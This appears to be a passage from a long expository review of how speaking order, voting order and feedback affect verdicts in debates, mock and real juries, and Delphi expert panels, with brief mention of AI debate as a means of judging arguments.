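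Tossing a coin for the order makes the contest fair, since before the toss neither Alice nor Bob expects to gain, but it doesn't give Alice the missing turn. The judge still ends at 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the toss. Having them argue simultaneously wouldn't help much either. The judge would end at 0.8 if Alice happened to defend the joint that Bob attacked, and at 0.2 if she defended the other one.

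Giving each debater a second argument would solve the problem, because Alice could then reveal both reinforcements and bring the judge's estimate to 1, whichever debater spoke first. More generally, Kovařík and Carey proved that a feature debate reaches the truth if each debater can make at least as many arguments as the question has relevant features.

### When taking turns helps the judge

The judge in feature debate takes each fact at face value, whereas a shrewder judge would wonder why a debater cited that fact and not another. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) looks for the best rule such a judge could adopt when there is time for only two arguments.

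In their example, five equally weighty facts each favour one side, and the right verdict is the side that most of them favour. Suppose the facts are five inspection reports on the bridge. Both debaters have read all five, but each can cite only reports that favour her own side, and can't misquote them. Each report can favour either side, so there are 32 possible combinations, and the judge wants a rule that gives the wrong verdict in as few as possible.

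Merely counting the cited reports is useless. With one report from each side, nearly every debate is a tie, and breaking ties with a coin gives 15 wrong verdicts on average. A better rule specifies which replies count:

| Report the opener cites | Replies that defeat it | Reports that must all favour the opener for her to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
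| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

If the opener cites report 2 and her opponent replies with report 1 or 4, the judge concludes that reports 3 and 5 must also favour the opener, since otherwise her opponent would have cited one of them. The judge thus learns about four reports from two arguments. This rule gives the wrong verdict in only three of the 32 cases. The opener wrongly wins if only reports 1 and 2, or only reports 3 and 4, favour her, and wrongly loses if only reports 1, 3 and 5 do.

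Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no other rule for two arguments does better. If one debater makes both arguments, the best rule requires either two reports from among 1, 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5, and it gives four wrong verdicts. If both debaters argue simultaneously, the best rule gives five wrong verdicts. A debater who hasn't heard the other side can't be required to answer it, so the judge learns less from what the debater leaves out.

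Every optimal rule in their example also has an order effect. Under the rule in the table, the order decides the verdict for four of the ten possible pairs of reports. If one side cites report 1 and the other cites report 3, whichever side opened wins, even though the judge sees the same two reports either way. The opener also wins with reports 1 and 4 and with reports 3 and 5, but the side that replied wins with reports 4 and 5. A swap test on the finished exchange would mark this judge as inconsistent, although no judge limited to two such arguments could be more accurate.

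Rerunning the whole debate with the other side opening is a fairer test. The two orders then give different verdicts in six of the 32 cases. One verdict must be wrong in each of these, so the two orders average at least three errors, exactly the number that the rule produces. The reasoning behind Kovařík and Carey's bound therefore also applies to yes-or-no verdicts. The average error rate is at least half the share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed.

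### How general the advantage is

Glazer and Rubinstein said they were not offering a general theory of debate. Their best rule is also hard to describe in ordinary language. When they restricted the judge to a simpler rule, the number of wrong verdicts rose to seven, which is more than with a single speaker. Under the simpler rule, a debater must answer an argument about a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and an argument about any other city with another city outside the Far East.

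People seem to apply something like the simpler rule. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by choosing equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another group of 58 students, 69% thought a report about Wednesday's television programmes answered one about Tuesday's better than a report about Thursday's would. This suggests that people expect a debater to address the nearest point and hold it against her if she doesn't, though the students chose arguments and did not judge a debate.

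Debate works better still when debaters can make claims that the other side can challenge. If the opener lists three reports that she says favour her, and loses only if her opponent shows that one of them doesn't, the verdict is always right. This method needs only one piece of evidence, but the opponent must hear the list before replying. Researchers studying AI debate have also recently looked for rules that reward honesty. In an earlier protocol, every dishonest strategy had a reply that could beat it, but finding that reply could require knowing the strategy in detail. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

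The case for taking turns depends on arguments being short. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, studied speakers who can each publish an investigation as revealing as they like, so a single turn can reveal everything. In that setting, speaking in sequence never gives the judge more information than speaking simultaneously, provided speakers don't randomise and can freely correlate their investigations with one another's. If there are only two states of the world, the last speaker prefers speaking in sequence, because she can always add to what the others have published. Hu and Sobel, in *Getting Permission*, likewise found that a manager who consults experts about projects can do as well with a carefully designed sequence as with simultaneous consultation, but no better.

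Simultaneous argument can also work very well when one side has much more evidence. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 to choose from and the other has eight, so both can comply, and the examples alone don't show who has more. The politician can announce beforehand that certain arbitrary sets of four will count for more. The better-supplied economist has 35,960 possible sets and her rival has 70, so she can nearly always find one that wins. They proved that some such rule picks the right economist more than 99.99% of the time, if each knows what the other could cite. With a three-to-two split, as in many of Glazer and Rubinstein's cases, the difference in evidence gives the judge much less information.

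The last word can be valuable even when the judge draws every possible inference. *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) proves that when two litigants can call the same witnesses, neither can prefer to go first, and both may prefer to go second. In the paper's example, the prosecutor sometimes has a witness who proves guilt. If the defendant goes first, the prosecutor can hold this witness back, because the threat of calling her stops a guilty defendant from presenting a stronger case. The guilty defendant then offers the same weak evidence as some innocent ones, and the judge may convict them all. If the prosecutor goes first, he has to call the witness whenever he has her, because otherwise a guilty defendant's reply would win an acquittal. The judge can then treat her absence as a sign of innocence.

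Speaking first can also be an advantage. *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020) shows that it can help when litigants have different witnesses, because it commits the first speaker to a line of evidence. *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition* finds that when jurors debate for a limited time, the last proposal has the advantage if their biases outweigh their impatience, and the first proposal does if impatience is stronger.

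### What to expect from real judges

If feature debate is a good guide, the last word should matter most when turns are few and a debater can raise plausible objections that take a whole turn to answer. Some experimenters have measured a bias towards second speakers, which is why *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns. But such a bias could have a simpler cause, such as judges remembering the latest argument best.

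The models leave out memory and attention. In feature debate, the judge's final belief depends only on which facts the debaters revealed, so reading the same facts in a different order would not change it. Real judges may forget early arguments, or form an early view that affects how they interpret the rest. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that anchoring and framing could give the first speaker an advantage in some real debates. If that advantage cancelled out the value of the last word, reversing the speaking order would barely change the payoffs, and their check would not detect a debate that ended far from the truth.

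The check also assumes that both debaters argue as well as possible. Language models don't, and the same two models can produce different debates on repeated runs in the same order. An experimenter would have to repeat each order several times to learn how much of the change came from the reversal.

Experiments with mock juries, by contrast, usually fix each side's evidence and vary only the order in which jurors hear it. As D'Agostino and Seidmann point out, this means neither side can adapt its case to the other's. The experiments can therefore detect effects of memory and anchoring, but not the strategic value of speaking last.

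## What jury research shows about voting order, first ballots and the last word

Psychologists have studied both the order in which lawyers present evidence and the order in which jurors later speak and vote. They have mostly used mock juries, groups of volunteers who read or watch a shortened trial and then deliberate. They had little choice, because most US states and the federal government banned access to the jury room after researchers taped several real deliberations in 1955. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, of which 136 used mock juries. The rest used court records or interviews with former jurors, and a few were field studies.

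### The fourth voter

James Davis and colleagues ran the experiments that bear most directly on voting order. They studied straw polls, the non-binding votes that juries take during deliberation. AOM Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* mentions a finding that two thirds of juries take an unofficial vote within half an hour of starting.

In *Effects of straw polls on group decision making* (1988), Davis, Stasson and colleagues formed mock juries of six in which three people leaned towards guilty and three towards not guilty. Some juries voted all at once. In others, one faction voted first, so the fourth voter had just heard three votes against her view. Some juries took the poll before any discussion and others after five minutes of it. The table gives the approximate share of fourth voters who voted against their own leaning.

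| Fourth voter's own leaning | Three votes she has just heard | Switched in an early poll | Switched in a late poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | Guilty | 32% | 0% |
| Guilty | Not guilty | 27% | 53% |

Before any discussion, roughly three in ten of these voters switched sides, whether they leaned guilty or not guilty. For those who leaned not guilty, that was about five times the rate of switching among jurors who all voted at once. After five minutes of discussion, none of the jurors who leaned not guilty switched, but more than half of those who leaned guilty did.

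In the cascade model, every later speaker copies once one side leads by two votes, yet most of these fourth voters held out against a lead of three in the early poll. They had less reason to copy than the engineers, because a juror has seen the same trial as the people who voted before her. She can learn from their votes how they read the evidence, but not any facts she missed.

The asymmetry in the late polls fits a leniency bias that researchers have found in many mock juries. Devine and colleagues describe an analysis by MacCoun and Kerr that combined 12 studies. When two thirds of a jury initially favoured acquittal, the jury acquitted 94% of the time, but when two thirds favoured conviction, it convicted only 67% of the time. The likely cause is the standard of proof, which requires jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. A juror who leans towards guilty and hears three votes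 to acquit learns that three people who watched the same trial have doubts, which is some reason to acquit. But a juror who leans towards not guilty still has her own doubt after hearing three guilty votes. Discussion probably widens the gap, because it is easier to raise a doubt than to resolve one in five minutes.

### From votes to verdicts

Voting order changed verdicts less than it changed votes. The juries acquitted 75% of the time when the not-guilty faction voted first, 61% when the guilty faction voted first, and 69% when jurors voted simultaneously. Voting first therefore shifted the acquittal rate six to eight points in a faction's favor.

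A rough calculation shows why the gain was modest. In the six-person mock juries that Devine and colleagues tabulated, those that began evenly split acquitted 52% of the time, and those that began 4 to 2 for acquittal did so 79% of the time. Permanently converting one juror in an evenly split jury to not guilty would therefore raise the chance of acquittal by about 27 percentage points. But if only 27% of fourth voters switch, the average gain is about 7 points, and if 53% switch, it is about 15. The gain would be smaller still if some jurors gave way in a straw poll without really changing their minds and switched back later. Devine and colleagues thought that polling order probably affects individual jurors but its effect on verdicts was still unclear.

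Davis's arrangement would also be unusual in a real jury. If six evenly split jurors vote in random order, the first three votes all come from the same side only one time in ten. Even splits are also rare. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials for *The American Jury* (1966) and found only ten juries that were evenly divided on the first ballot. But Devine and colleagues point out that voting order need not be random, since a foreperson who knows which jurors agree with her can start the poll with them.

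A minority that votes first can briefly look like a majority. In *Some social mechanics of group decision making* (1989), Davis, Kameda and colleagues had the two minority members vote first in mock juries split 4 to 2. The third voter, a majority member, was much more likely to change her vote than a comparable juror in a simultaneous poll. In a later experiment on civil damages, jurors' recommendations depended on whether the sums they heard before their turn had been rising or falling, especially if the jury had already talked for five minutes.

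The order of questions can matter too. In a 1984 experiment, Davis and colleagues had mock juries decide on three charges arising from one incident. Some juries started with the most serious charge and others with the least serious, so the middle charge, aggravated battery, came second in both orders. Juries convicted on it more often when they had started with the most serious charge. They were also more likely to convict on a later charge if they had convicted on an earlier one.

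### Voting games

Most mock trials have no known correct verdict, so these experiments can't show whether voting in sequence makes juries less accurate. Laboratory games can measure accuracy because the experimenter knows the answer. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reports that groups choose better when members first vote independently and can then revise their votes after seeing the others', but worse when members see earlier votes before casting an independent one. As with the engineers and the bridge, this can happen even when copying makes sense for each person.

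Sequential voting should have an advantage over simultaneous voting in games where players want different outcomes and everyone knows what everyone wants. In theory, a player who knows the earlier votes and can predict the later ones has a simple best strategy, and the option most players prefer always wins. Simultaneous voting has many equilibria, some of which go against the majority. When experimenters tested this, players departed far from the predicted strategy, and sequential voting did not produce the majority's preferred outcome significantly more often. Emotional reactions to earlier votes seem to have interfered.

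Dekel and Piccione's proof that order need not matter assumes that voters consider when their own vote would change the result. People do some of this reasoning. In laboratory experiments, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that members of committees that had to be unanimous often voted against their own private information, as the theory predicts, and did so more often in larger committees.

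But people may also respond to being decisive in ways the theory leaves out. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, found that people vote differently when the count is close to the number needed for a decision. In jury votes from Louisiana, the number of verdicts jumped at the vote count needed to convict. Juries that stop deliberating as soon as they have enough votes would produce the same jump, so the court data alone don't prove that being decisive influenced jurors. The paper's finding that people punish more when they are in the pivotal position is better evidence. Voting order can therefore also matter by determining who is in that position.

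### Why a strong first majority is not an order effect

The best-known result in jury research is that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins. Kalven and Zeisel found this in over 90% of the trials for which they had reconstructed the first vote, and concluded that deliberation seldom decides the verdict. The relationship is strong enough that *Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) uses the number of jurors who initially favour conviction to estimate the chance of a guilty verdict, as part of a method for judging whether a trial might have ended differently.

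Devine and colleagues combined the available studies to show what happened after each initial split. These are their figures for juries of six:

| Jurors for guilty at the start | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52 | 98.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 164 | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 365 | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 447 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 344 | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
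| 1 | 193 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |
| 0 | 97 | 0.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The numbers for juries of twelve are smaller, but the pattern is similar. Among juries that reached a verdict, those that began with ten or more members for conviction always convicted, and those that began with seven or fewer usually acquitted. Of the 44 juries that began with eight or nine for conviction, 25 hung, 16 convicted and 3 acquitted.

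None of this shows that order matters. A jury may start 5 to 1 for conviction because the evidence is strong. Waters and Hans (2009) report in *A Jury of One* that in real felony trials, jurors' first votes were strongly related to the strength of the evidence, whether jurors or judges rated it. The five would also outnumber the one no matter who voted first. To find an order effect, an experimenter has to keep the opinions fixed and change the voting order, as Davis did. The first-ballot figures may still contain a small order effect, because jurors who vote aloud can influence those who vote after them. Interviews after the trial can't separate a juror's own leaning from the vote she cast after hearing others.

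Majorities could also win because they have more arguments, not because they apply pressure. Stasser and colleagues tested this in 1984 with mock juries that had a two-thirds majority. In some conditions, they had two members of the majority argue for the opposite verdict. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments they heard for each verdict, not the initial count of opinions. Pressure seems to matter more later on. In Tanford and Penrod's study of mock juries deciding on three charges, what jurors said helped most to explain the verdict on the first charge, while faction size seemed to matter more on the other two.

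Kerr (1981) also found some momentum in mock juries. Opinions usually shifted slowly at first, then faster as agreement approached, and rarely shifted back. The first change of mind predicted the verdict better than the initial vote count did. One defection may encourage others, but the first juror to defect may also have been responding to an argument that later persuaded everyone else.

Real juries differ from mock ones in ways that affect how far these numbers can be trusted. Among the mock and real juries of six that began 3 to 3 and reached a verdict, only 22% convicted. Half of Kalven and Zeisel's ten evenly divided real juries convicted, as did 71% of a later set of 24 real juries with even first ballots. Waters and Hans cite another study of real juries that also did not find the expected leniency. The swing towards acquittal in Davis's late polls may therefore be partly due to the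 laboratory setting. Mock juries, which typically have half an hour to agree, also hang more often than real ones. Only about 6% of real criminal juries in state courts fail to reach a verdict.

Waters and Hans analyzed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors who had served in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. More than a third said that as a "one-person jury" they would have reached a different verdict from their jury's. If they understood the question as intended, many had gone along with a verdict they privately opposed. But some may have given the view they held before deliberation, and could have changed their minds by the time they voted.

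### Secret ballots and the way a jury organises its talk

Secret ballots keep jurors from hearing other votes before casting their own, so they should help if hearing earlier votes causes jurors to switch. Experiments comparing secret with public polls have found a more complicated effect. In a 1976 experiment by Davis and colleagues, juries that voted privately changed their minds quickly at first and then more slowly, while juries that voted publicly did the opposite. Perhaps people hesitate to be the first to change sides in front of others, and find it easier once someone else has.

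The effect of polling method on verdicts depends on the case and the size of the jury. Kerr and MacCoun (1985) found that the type of poll made no difference in clear cases. In close cases, public polling made juries of six less likely to hang and juries of twelve more likely. Devine and colleagues nonetheless recommended that judges suggest secret ballots, to avoid order effects and reduce pressure on the minority. Secret ballots are a sensible way to keep jurors from copying each other's votes, but there is little direct evidence that they lead to better verdicts.

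They also recommended that juries discuss the evidence thoroughly before voting. Hastie and colleagues had found in 1983 that some 28% of mock juries voted at once and then organised their discussion around the verdicts (a verdict-driven style), 35% went through the evidence before voting (an evidence-driven style), and 38% mixed the two. According to *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, which draws on this research to advise medical examiners, evidence-driven discussions take longer and lead to more consensus, while verdict-driven ones set people against each other. Much of this comparison is between juries that chose their own style, and a jury may be more willing to vote immediately when the case looks easy.

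Kameda avoided that problem in 1991 by telling mock civil juries how to proceed. Some juries worked through two legal criteria separately, while others approached the verdict as a whole. The procedure affected whether juries held the defendant liable, and the effect reversed depending on whether liability required both criteria or only one.

Whether a jury votes first on the verdict or on each criterion can produce such a reversal, even if every juror's opinion stays the same. Suppose two of six jurors think only the first criterion is met, two think only the second is, and two think both are. If the law requires both, only two jurors would vote for liability. But each criterion has four supporters, so a jury that votes on the criteria separately will find the defendant liable. Now suppose one criterion is enough, and two jurors accept only the first, two accept only the second and two accept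 neither. Four jurors would vote for liability, but a jury that votes on the criteria separately will not find the defendant liable, because neither criterion has a majority.

Who talks to whom first can also decide the outcome. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) gave a capital case to six-person mock juries in which four members initially favoured one verdict and two favoured the other. Half the juries began as a single group. The other half first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. Juries that began as one group usually chose the death penalty, while those that began in subgroups never did, and most of them failed to reach a verdict.

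In the subgroup where they held a local majority, the minority members had time to find each other and win over the third juror. If they did, the full jury would start again at 3 to 3. The result doesn't mean that subgroups always protect minorities, because dividing six people into threes at random would put both minority members in the same group only 40% of the time. Otherwise, each would face two opponents, and both might give in before the full jury met.

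### Talking before all the evidence is in

Courts traditionally forbid jurors to discuss a case until they have heard all the evidence. The worry is a primacy effect, in which jurors who talk after hearing only the plaintiff or prosecution commit themselves to that side. But Arizona and several other states have allowed some discussion during trials, and field research there generally found no systematic bias in verdicts.

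Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung tested this in a 2018 experiment, which Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises. Some mock juries in a civil trial could discuss the case after the plaintiff's evidence and before the defendant's, while others could not. Kerr and Jung also varied whether the strong evidence for each side came early or late, to separate an effect of timing from a preference for one side.

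The share of juries that found for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between those that had talked early and those that had not. Juries that had talked early gave more weight to evidence they heard after the discussion, a recency effect and the opposite of what courts had feared. Kerr and Jung attribute this to jurors treating the earlier evidence as already covered and spending their final deliberation on what was new.

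This doesn't necessarily favour the defendant, even though the defence presents its case second. If the defendant's evidence is very weak, paying more attention to it helps the plaintiff. Such effects could cancel out across many trials, which would explain why field studies in real courts found no average bias towards either side, even if the bias in individual cases is large.

Kerr and Jung's juries had one short discussion halfway through a trial with evenly balanced sides. Regular discussions, or a longer trial, might produce a weaker effect or none. A discussion near the beginning or end would leave little room for an effect, since nearly all the evidence would come either after or before it. Kerr and Jung recommended keeping the traditional ban on discussion during the trial until researchers know more.

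### Judging piece by piece or all at once

A single juror or judge may also form an opinion as she goes along, without talking to anyone. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues use the term "evaluation bias" to mean that making a judgment, as opposed to just observing the information, affects what people think. If such effects are strong, it matters when someone has to give an opinion, as well as in what order the evidence comes.

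Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Half saw the prosecution's evidence first and half saw the defence's first. Some rated the probability of guilt after each piece, and others only after each set of four. Among those who judged piece by piece, the average final rating was 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. People in this group were also more likely to vote guilty if the prosecution came last. Among those who judged whole sets, order made no significant difference to either the rating or the verdict.

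In a second experiment, with 93 people in the analysis, participants judged the first side piece by piece and the second side all at once. The final ratings were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that later evidence gains extra weight when people judge it piece by piece, and that judging the first side that way doesn't create the effect.

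Qiao and Lagnado also checked the ratings against Bayes' rule. At every stage, participants estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate what the rating should be. In the piece-by-piece group, the ratings were close to the calculated values. This makes the recency effect harder to explain, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order as long as the strength of each piece stays the same. Either people rated the same piece as stronger when it came later, or deviations too small to detect at any one step added up over eight steps. In both cases, each update could look reasonable even though the final judgment depended on the order.

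The earlier courtroom experiments reviewed in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) had conflicting results, and the timing of judgments explains only some of the conflict. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found recency whenever people judged after each piece of evidence, but when people judged only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information. These results agree fairly well with Qiao and Lagnado's. But Stone (1969) had mock jurors mark a tentative verdict after each side's case and found clear primacy. In 1972 Walker, Thibaut and colleagues varied both which side came first and whether its arguments went from weak to strong or the reverse, and found recency in three of four conditions.

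### Who should have the last word

Countries differ on who speaks last at a trial. In American federal courts, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence replies, and the prosecution then rebuts. German law gives the defendant the last word, and if the prosecution answers the defence lawyer's closing argument, the lawyer may speak again. English rules also let the defendant make final representations before the verdict. If recency effects are strong, the American order helps the prosecution.

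Engel and colleagues tested this with a case about Hans, an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. An eyewitness and a rare type of car pointed to him, but another sighting placed him somewhere he could hardly have reached in time. In the first experiment, with 221 participants, those who saw the incriminating evidence first and the evidence in Hans's favour last thought him less likely to be guilty than those who saw the two kinds mixed. The difference in verdicts was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

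A second experiment with 332 participants added a group that saw the evidence in Hans's favour first. Compared with the mixed order, ending with evidence in his favour lowered the share of guilty verdicts by roughly 10 percentage points, and ending with incriminating evidence raised it by almost 15. The clearest difference was between these two orders.

In both experiments, about half the participants also had to say which way they were leaning after seeing half the evidence. This should have strengthened any anchoring on a first impression. The table shows the values Engel and colleagues' statistical model predicts for these participants in the second experiment.

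| Evidence seen first | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Voted guilty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Hans | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| For Hans | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The groups ended in the opposite order from the one they had been in halfway. The provisional verdict had some influence, since people who had leaned towards guilty gave higher final estimates than others who had seen the evidence in the same order, but the later evidence outweighed it. Engel and colleagues describe this as people correcting for the bias in what they had seen first, and conclude that courts need not worry much about provisional opinions. "Correcting" is generous, because a full correction would have brought the groups' conviction rates together, and they still differed widely after all three groups had seen the same evidence.

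In this experiment, even people who gave a verdict only at the end showed recency. Qiao and Lagnado found no recency under roughly similar conditions. Memory may explain the difference, because Engel and colleagues showed each of the twelve pieces of information once and did not let anyone go back, while Qiao and Lagnado presented the evidence in sets. If so, a written record that the judge can reread should reduce recency, though neither experiment varied whether people could go back to the evidence.

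These results apply only indirectly to closing arguments. Both teams changed the order of the evidence, but real jurors have heard all of it before closing arguments begin, often over several days. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the long trial before closing arguments might cancel out an order effect, or that the lawyers' interpretations might add to it.

Real jurors also seem to decide more gradually than some trial lawyers think. Waters and Hans found that only 9% of the felony jurors they surveyed recalled leaning to one side during or just after the opening statements, although jury consultants they quote maintained that most jurors reach a view by then. Just over half said they began to lean while hearing evidence, especially the prosecution's, and 20% said they began to lean only during deliberations. Jurors gave these answers after the verdict and may have leaned earlier than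 they recalled, but the results suggest that late evidence could still influence many of them.

Participants in both courtroom experiments also decided alone. Deliberation could remove an individual's recency effect, since another juror may remember the early evidence. But if all the jurors have the same bias, the effect could carry over into the verdict. Kerr and Jung's mock jurors deliberated, and the later evidence still influenced their verdicts more than the early evidence.

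## Delphi and laboratory experiments on seeing other people's answers

Jurors who vote aloud or talk early can sway one another before everyone has formed a view. The Delphi method is designed to prevent this while still letting people learn from one another. Experts answer a question privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again.

The RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. In the original exercise, described in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy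 the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

### How the method works

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. Suppose a panel of engineers is estimating the cost of repairing a bridge. Each engineer first gives a figure on her own. The organiser works out the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the figures, and sends it to everyone. The engineers may then revise their figures, and the organiser invites anyone outside the range to defend her answer or reconsider it. In later questionnaires, the organiser passes on the arguments and asks for new figures. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the mean or median of the last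 round, so the engineers don't have to agree.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, follow a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright in listing four components of the Delphi method: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to rank or refusing to back down in public. As part of iteration, everyone commits to an independent estimate before seeing anyone else's, which matters a great deal for order effects. Controlled feedback means the organiser chooses what participants see of one another's answers.

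Delphi has no speaking order within a round, but it can still produce something like anchoring. A panelist whose answer falls outside the interquartile range must defend it or change it, while one inside the range doesn't have to explain. This pulls answers toward the middle of the first round, whether or not the middle is right. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases opinions converged markedly from round to round.

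### Comparisons with averaging and discussion

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. According to Gürçay and colleagues, the review found that Delphi beat the pooled answers of people working separately in 23 studies, with two ties, and beat ordinary discussion groups in five, also with two ties. This second-hand tally lists no studies in which Delphi did worse, which would be surprising across so many experiments, so it is better evidence that Delphi improves on these methods than of how much it improves on them.

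The comparison with pooled answers is more informative than the one with a discussion group, because it suggests that feedback improves on plain averaging. Delphi differs from a discussion group in many ways, so if it does better, the reason could be that nobody dominated, that people thought before talking, or that the organiser took a median while the discussion group had to agree on one number.

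### Which ingredient does the work

Answering the same question repeatedly doesn't seem to improve accuracy by itself. In one condition of Gürçay and colleagues' experiment, 92 students answered 16 factual questions twice without any contact, and their second answers were not significantly more accurate on any question. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), eight control groups of 40 people answered three times without seeing other answers. The error of the group average hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68 standard deviations of the first estimates.

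Feedback seems to improve accuracy. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that people who received either statistics or arguments as feedback became more accurate than people who received none. Best (1974) found that a Delphi group that received reasons as well as statistics was more accurate than one that received statistics alone.

In Gürçay and colleagues' other two conditions, groups of eight to ten students first answered alone, then saw everyone's estimates and confidence ratings and exchanged typed messages for 90 seconds before answering again. One condition paid students for their own accuracy and the other for the accuracy of the group's median. In both conditions, the second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Among students paid for group accuracy, the typical error on the height of the tallest building fell from 2,093 feet before the discussion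 to 948 feet after it. Discussion did not improve estimates of the share of Americans who own a pet. Because these groups saw numbers and reasons together, the experiment can't show how much the reasons added.

A much larger experiment also combined private answers with discussion. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answer eight questions alone, as Stafford describes in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. The researchers found that the combined answers from a few small debates were more accurate than the average of a large crowd.

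The evidence on anonymity comes mostly from outside Delphi. In a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, cited in *Integration of Social Information by Human Groups* (Granovskiy, Gold and colleagues, 2015), people were less likely to conform to a group's opinion when they answered privately than in public. The majority in that experiment was wrong, so the result shows less about groups whose majority is usually right. The jury experiments with secret ballots had mixed results.

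How the organiser combines the answers can matter more than any of this. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked students in Zurich about Swiss geography and crime. Most guesses were too low and a few were enormous, as the pooled first estimates show:

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
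| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Murders registered in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults registered in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses, which limits the effect of huge ones. It was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in 77.1% of cases, compared with only 21.3% for the ordinary mean. An organiser who reported the ordinary mean would therefore feed back a figure less accurate than most of the guesses behind it.

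### Agreement without accuracy

Critics have long objected that Delphi produces agreement, which people then mistake for accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues' experiment tests this well because it was in effect a Delphi exercise in which participants didn't share their reasons. They had 144 students, in 12 groups of 12, answer six questions five times each from isolated cubicles. For two questions, each group saw the mean of its previous answers. For another two, they saw everyone's answers from all previous rounds, and for the last two they saw no one else's answers. The researchers paid students for being close to the truth in every round, so nobody had a financial reason to conform.

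Seeing other people's answers made the estimates much more alike but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues also found that, with feedback, the correct answer typically lay about one place further from the middle of the 12 ranked estimates. Students who saw other people's answers nevertheless became more confident than those who did not.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem shows how such a result can arise. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, which measures their diversity. Suppose three engineers estimate a repair at 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 million, and the true cost is 1.7 million. Their average of 1.4 million has a squared error of 0.09, which is the average individual squared error of about 0.42 minus the variance of about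 0.33.

If all three move halfway to the average, their estimates become 1.05, 1.4 and 1.75 million. The average individual error falls to about 0.17, but the group's average is still 1.4 million. If they do this again, the highest estimate falls to 1.575 million. An outsider who saw only these final estimates could conclude that the cost was almost certainly below 1.6 million. The original estimates would have given a better idea of the uncertainty.

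### Why another experiment found an improvement

Becker and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers can make a group's average more accurate. They ran 13 trials, each with one group of 40 in which everybody had equal influence and another in which one person was central. In the equal groups, each participant gave an estimate, saw the average answer of four others, and revised it twice. The error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with a drop in 12 of the 13 trials. The typical individual error fell further, from 0.99 to 0.76.

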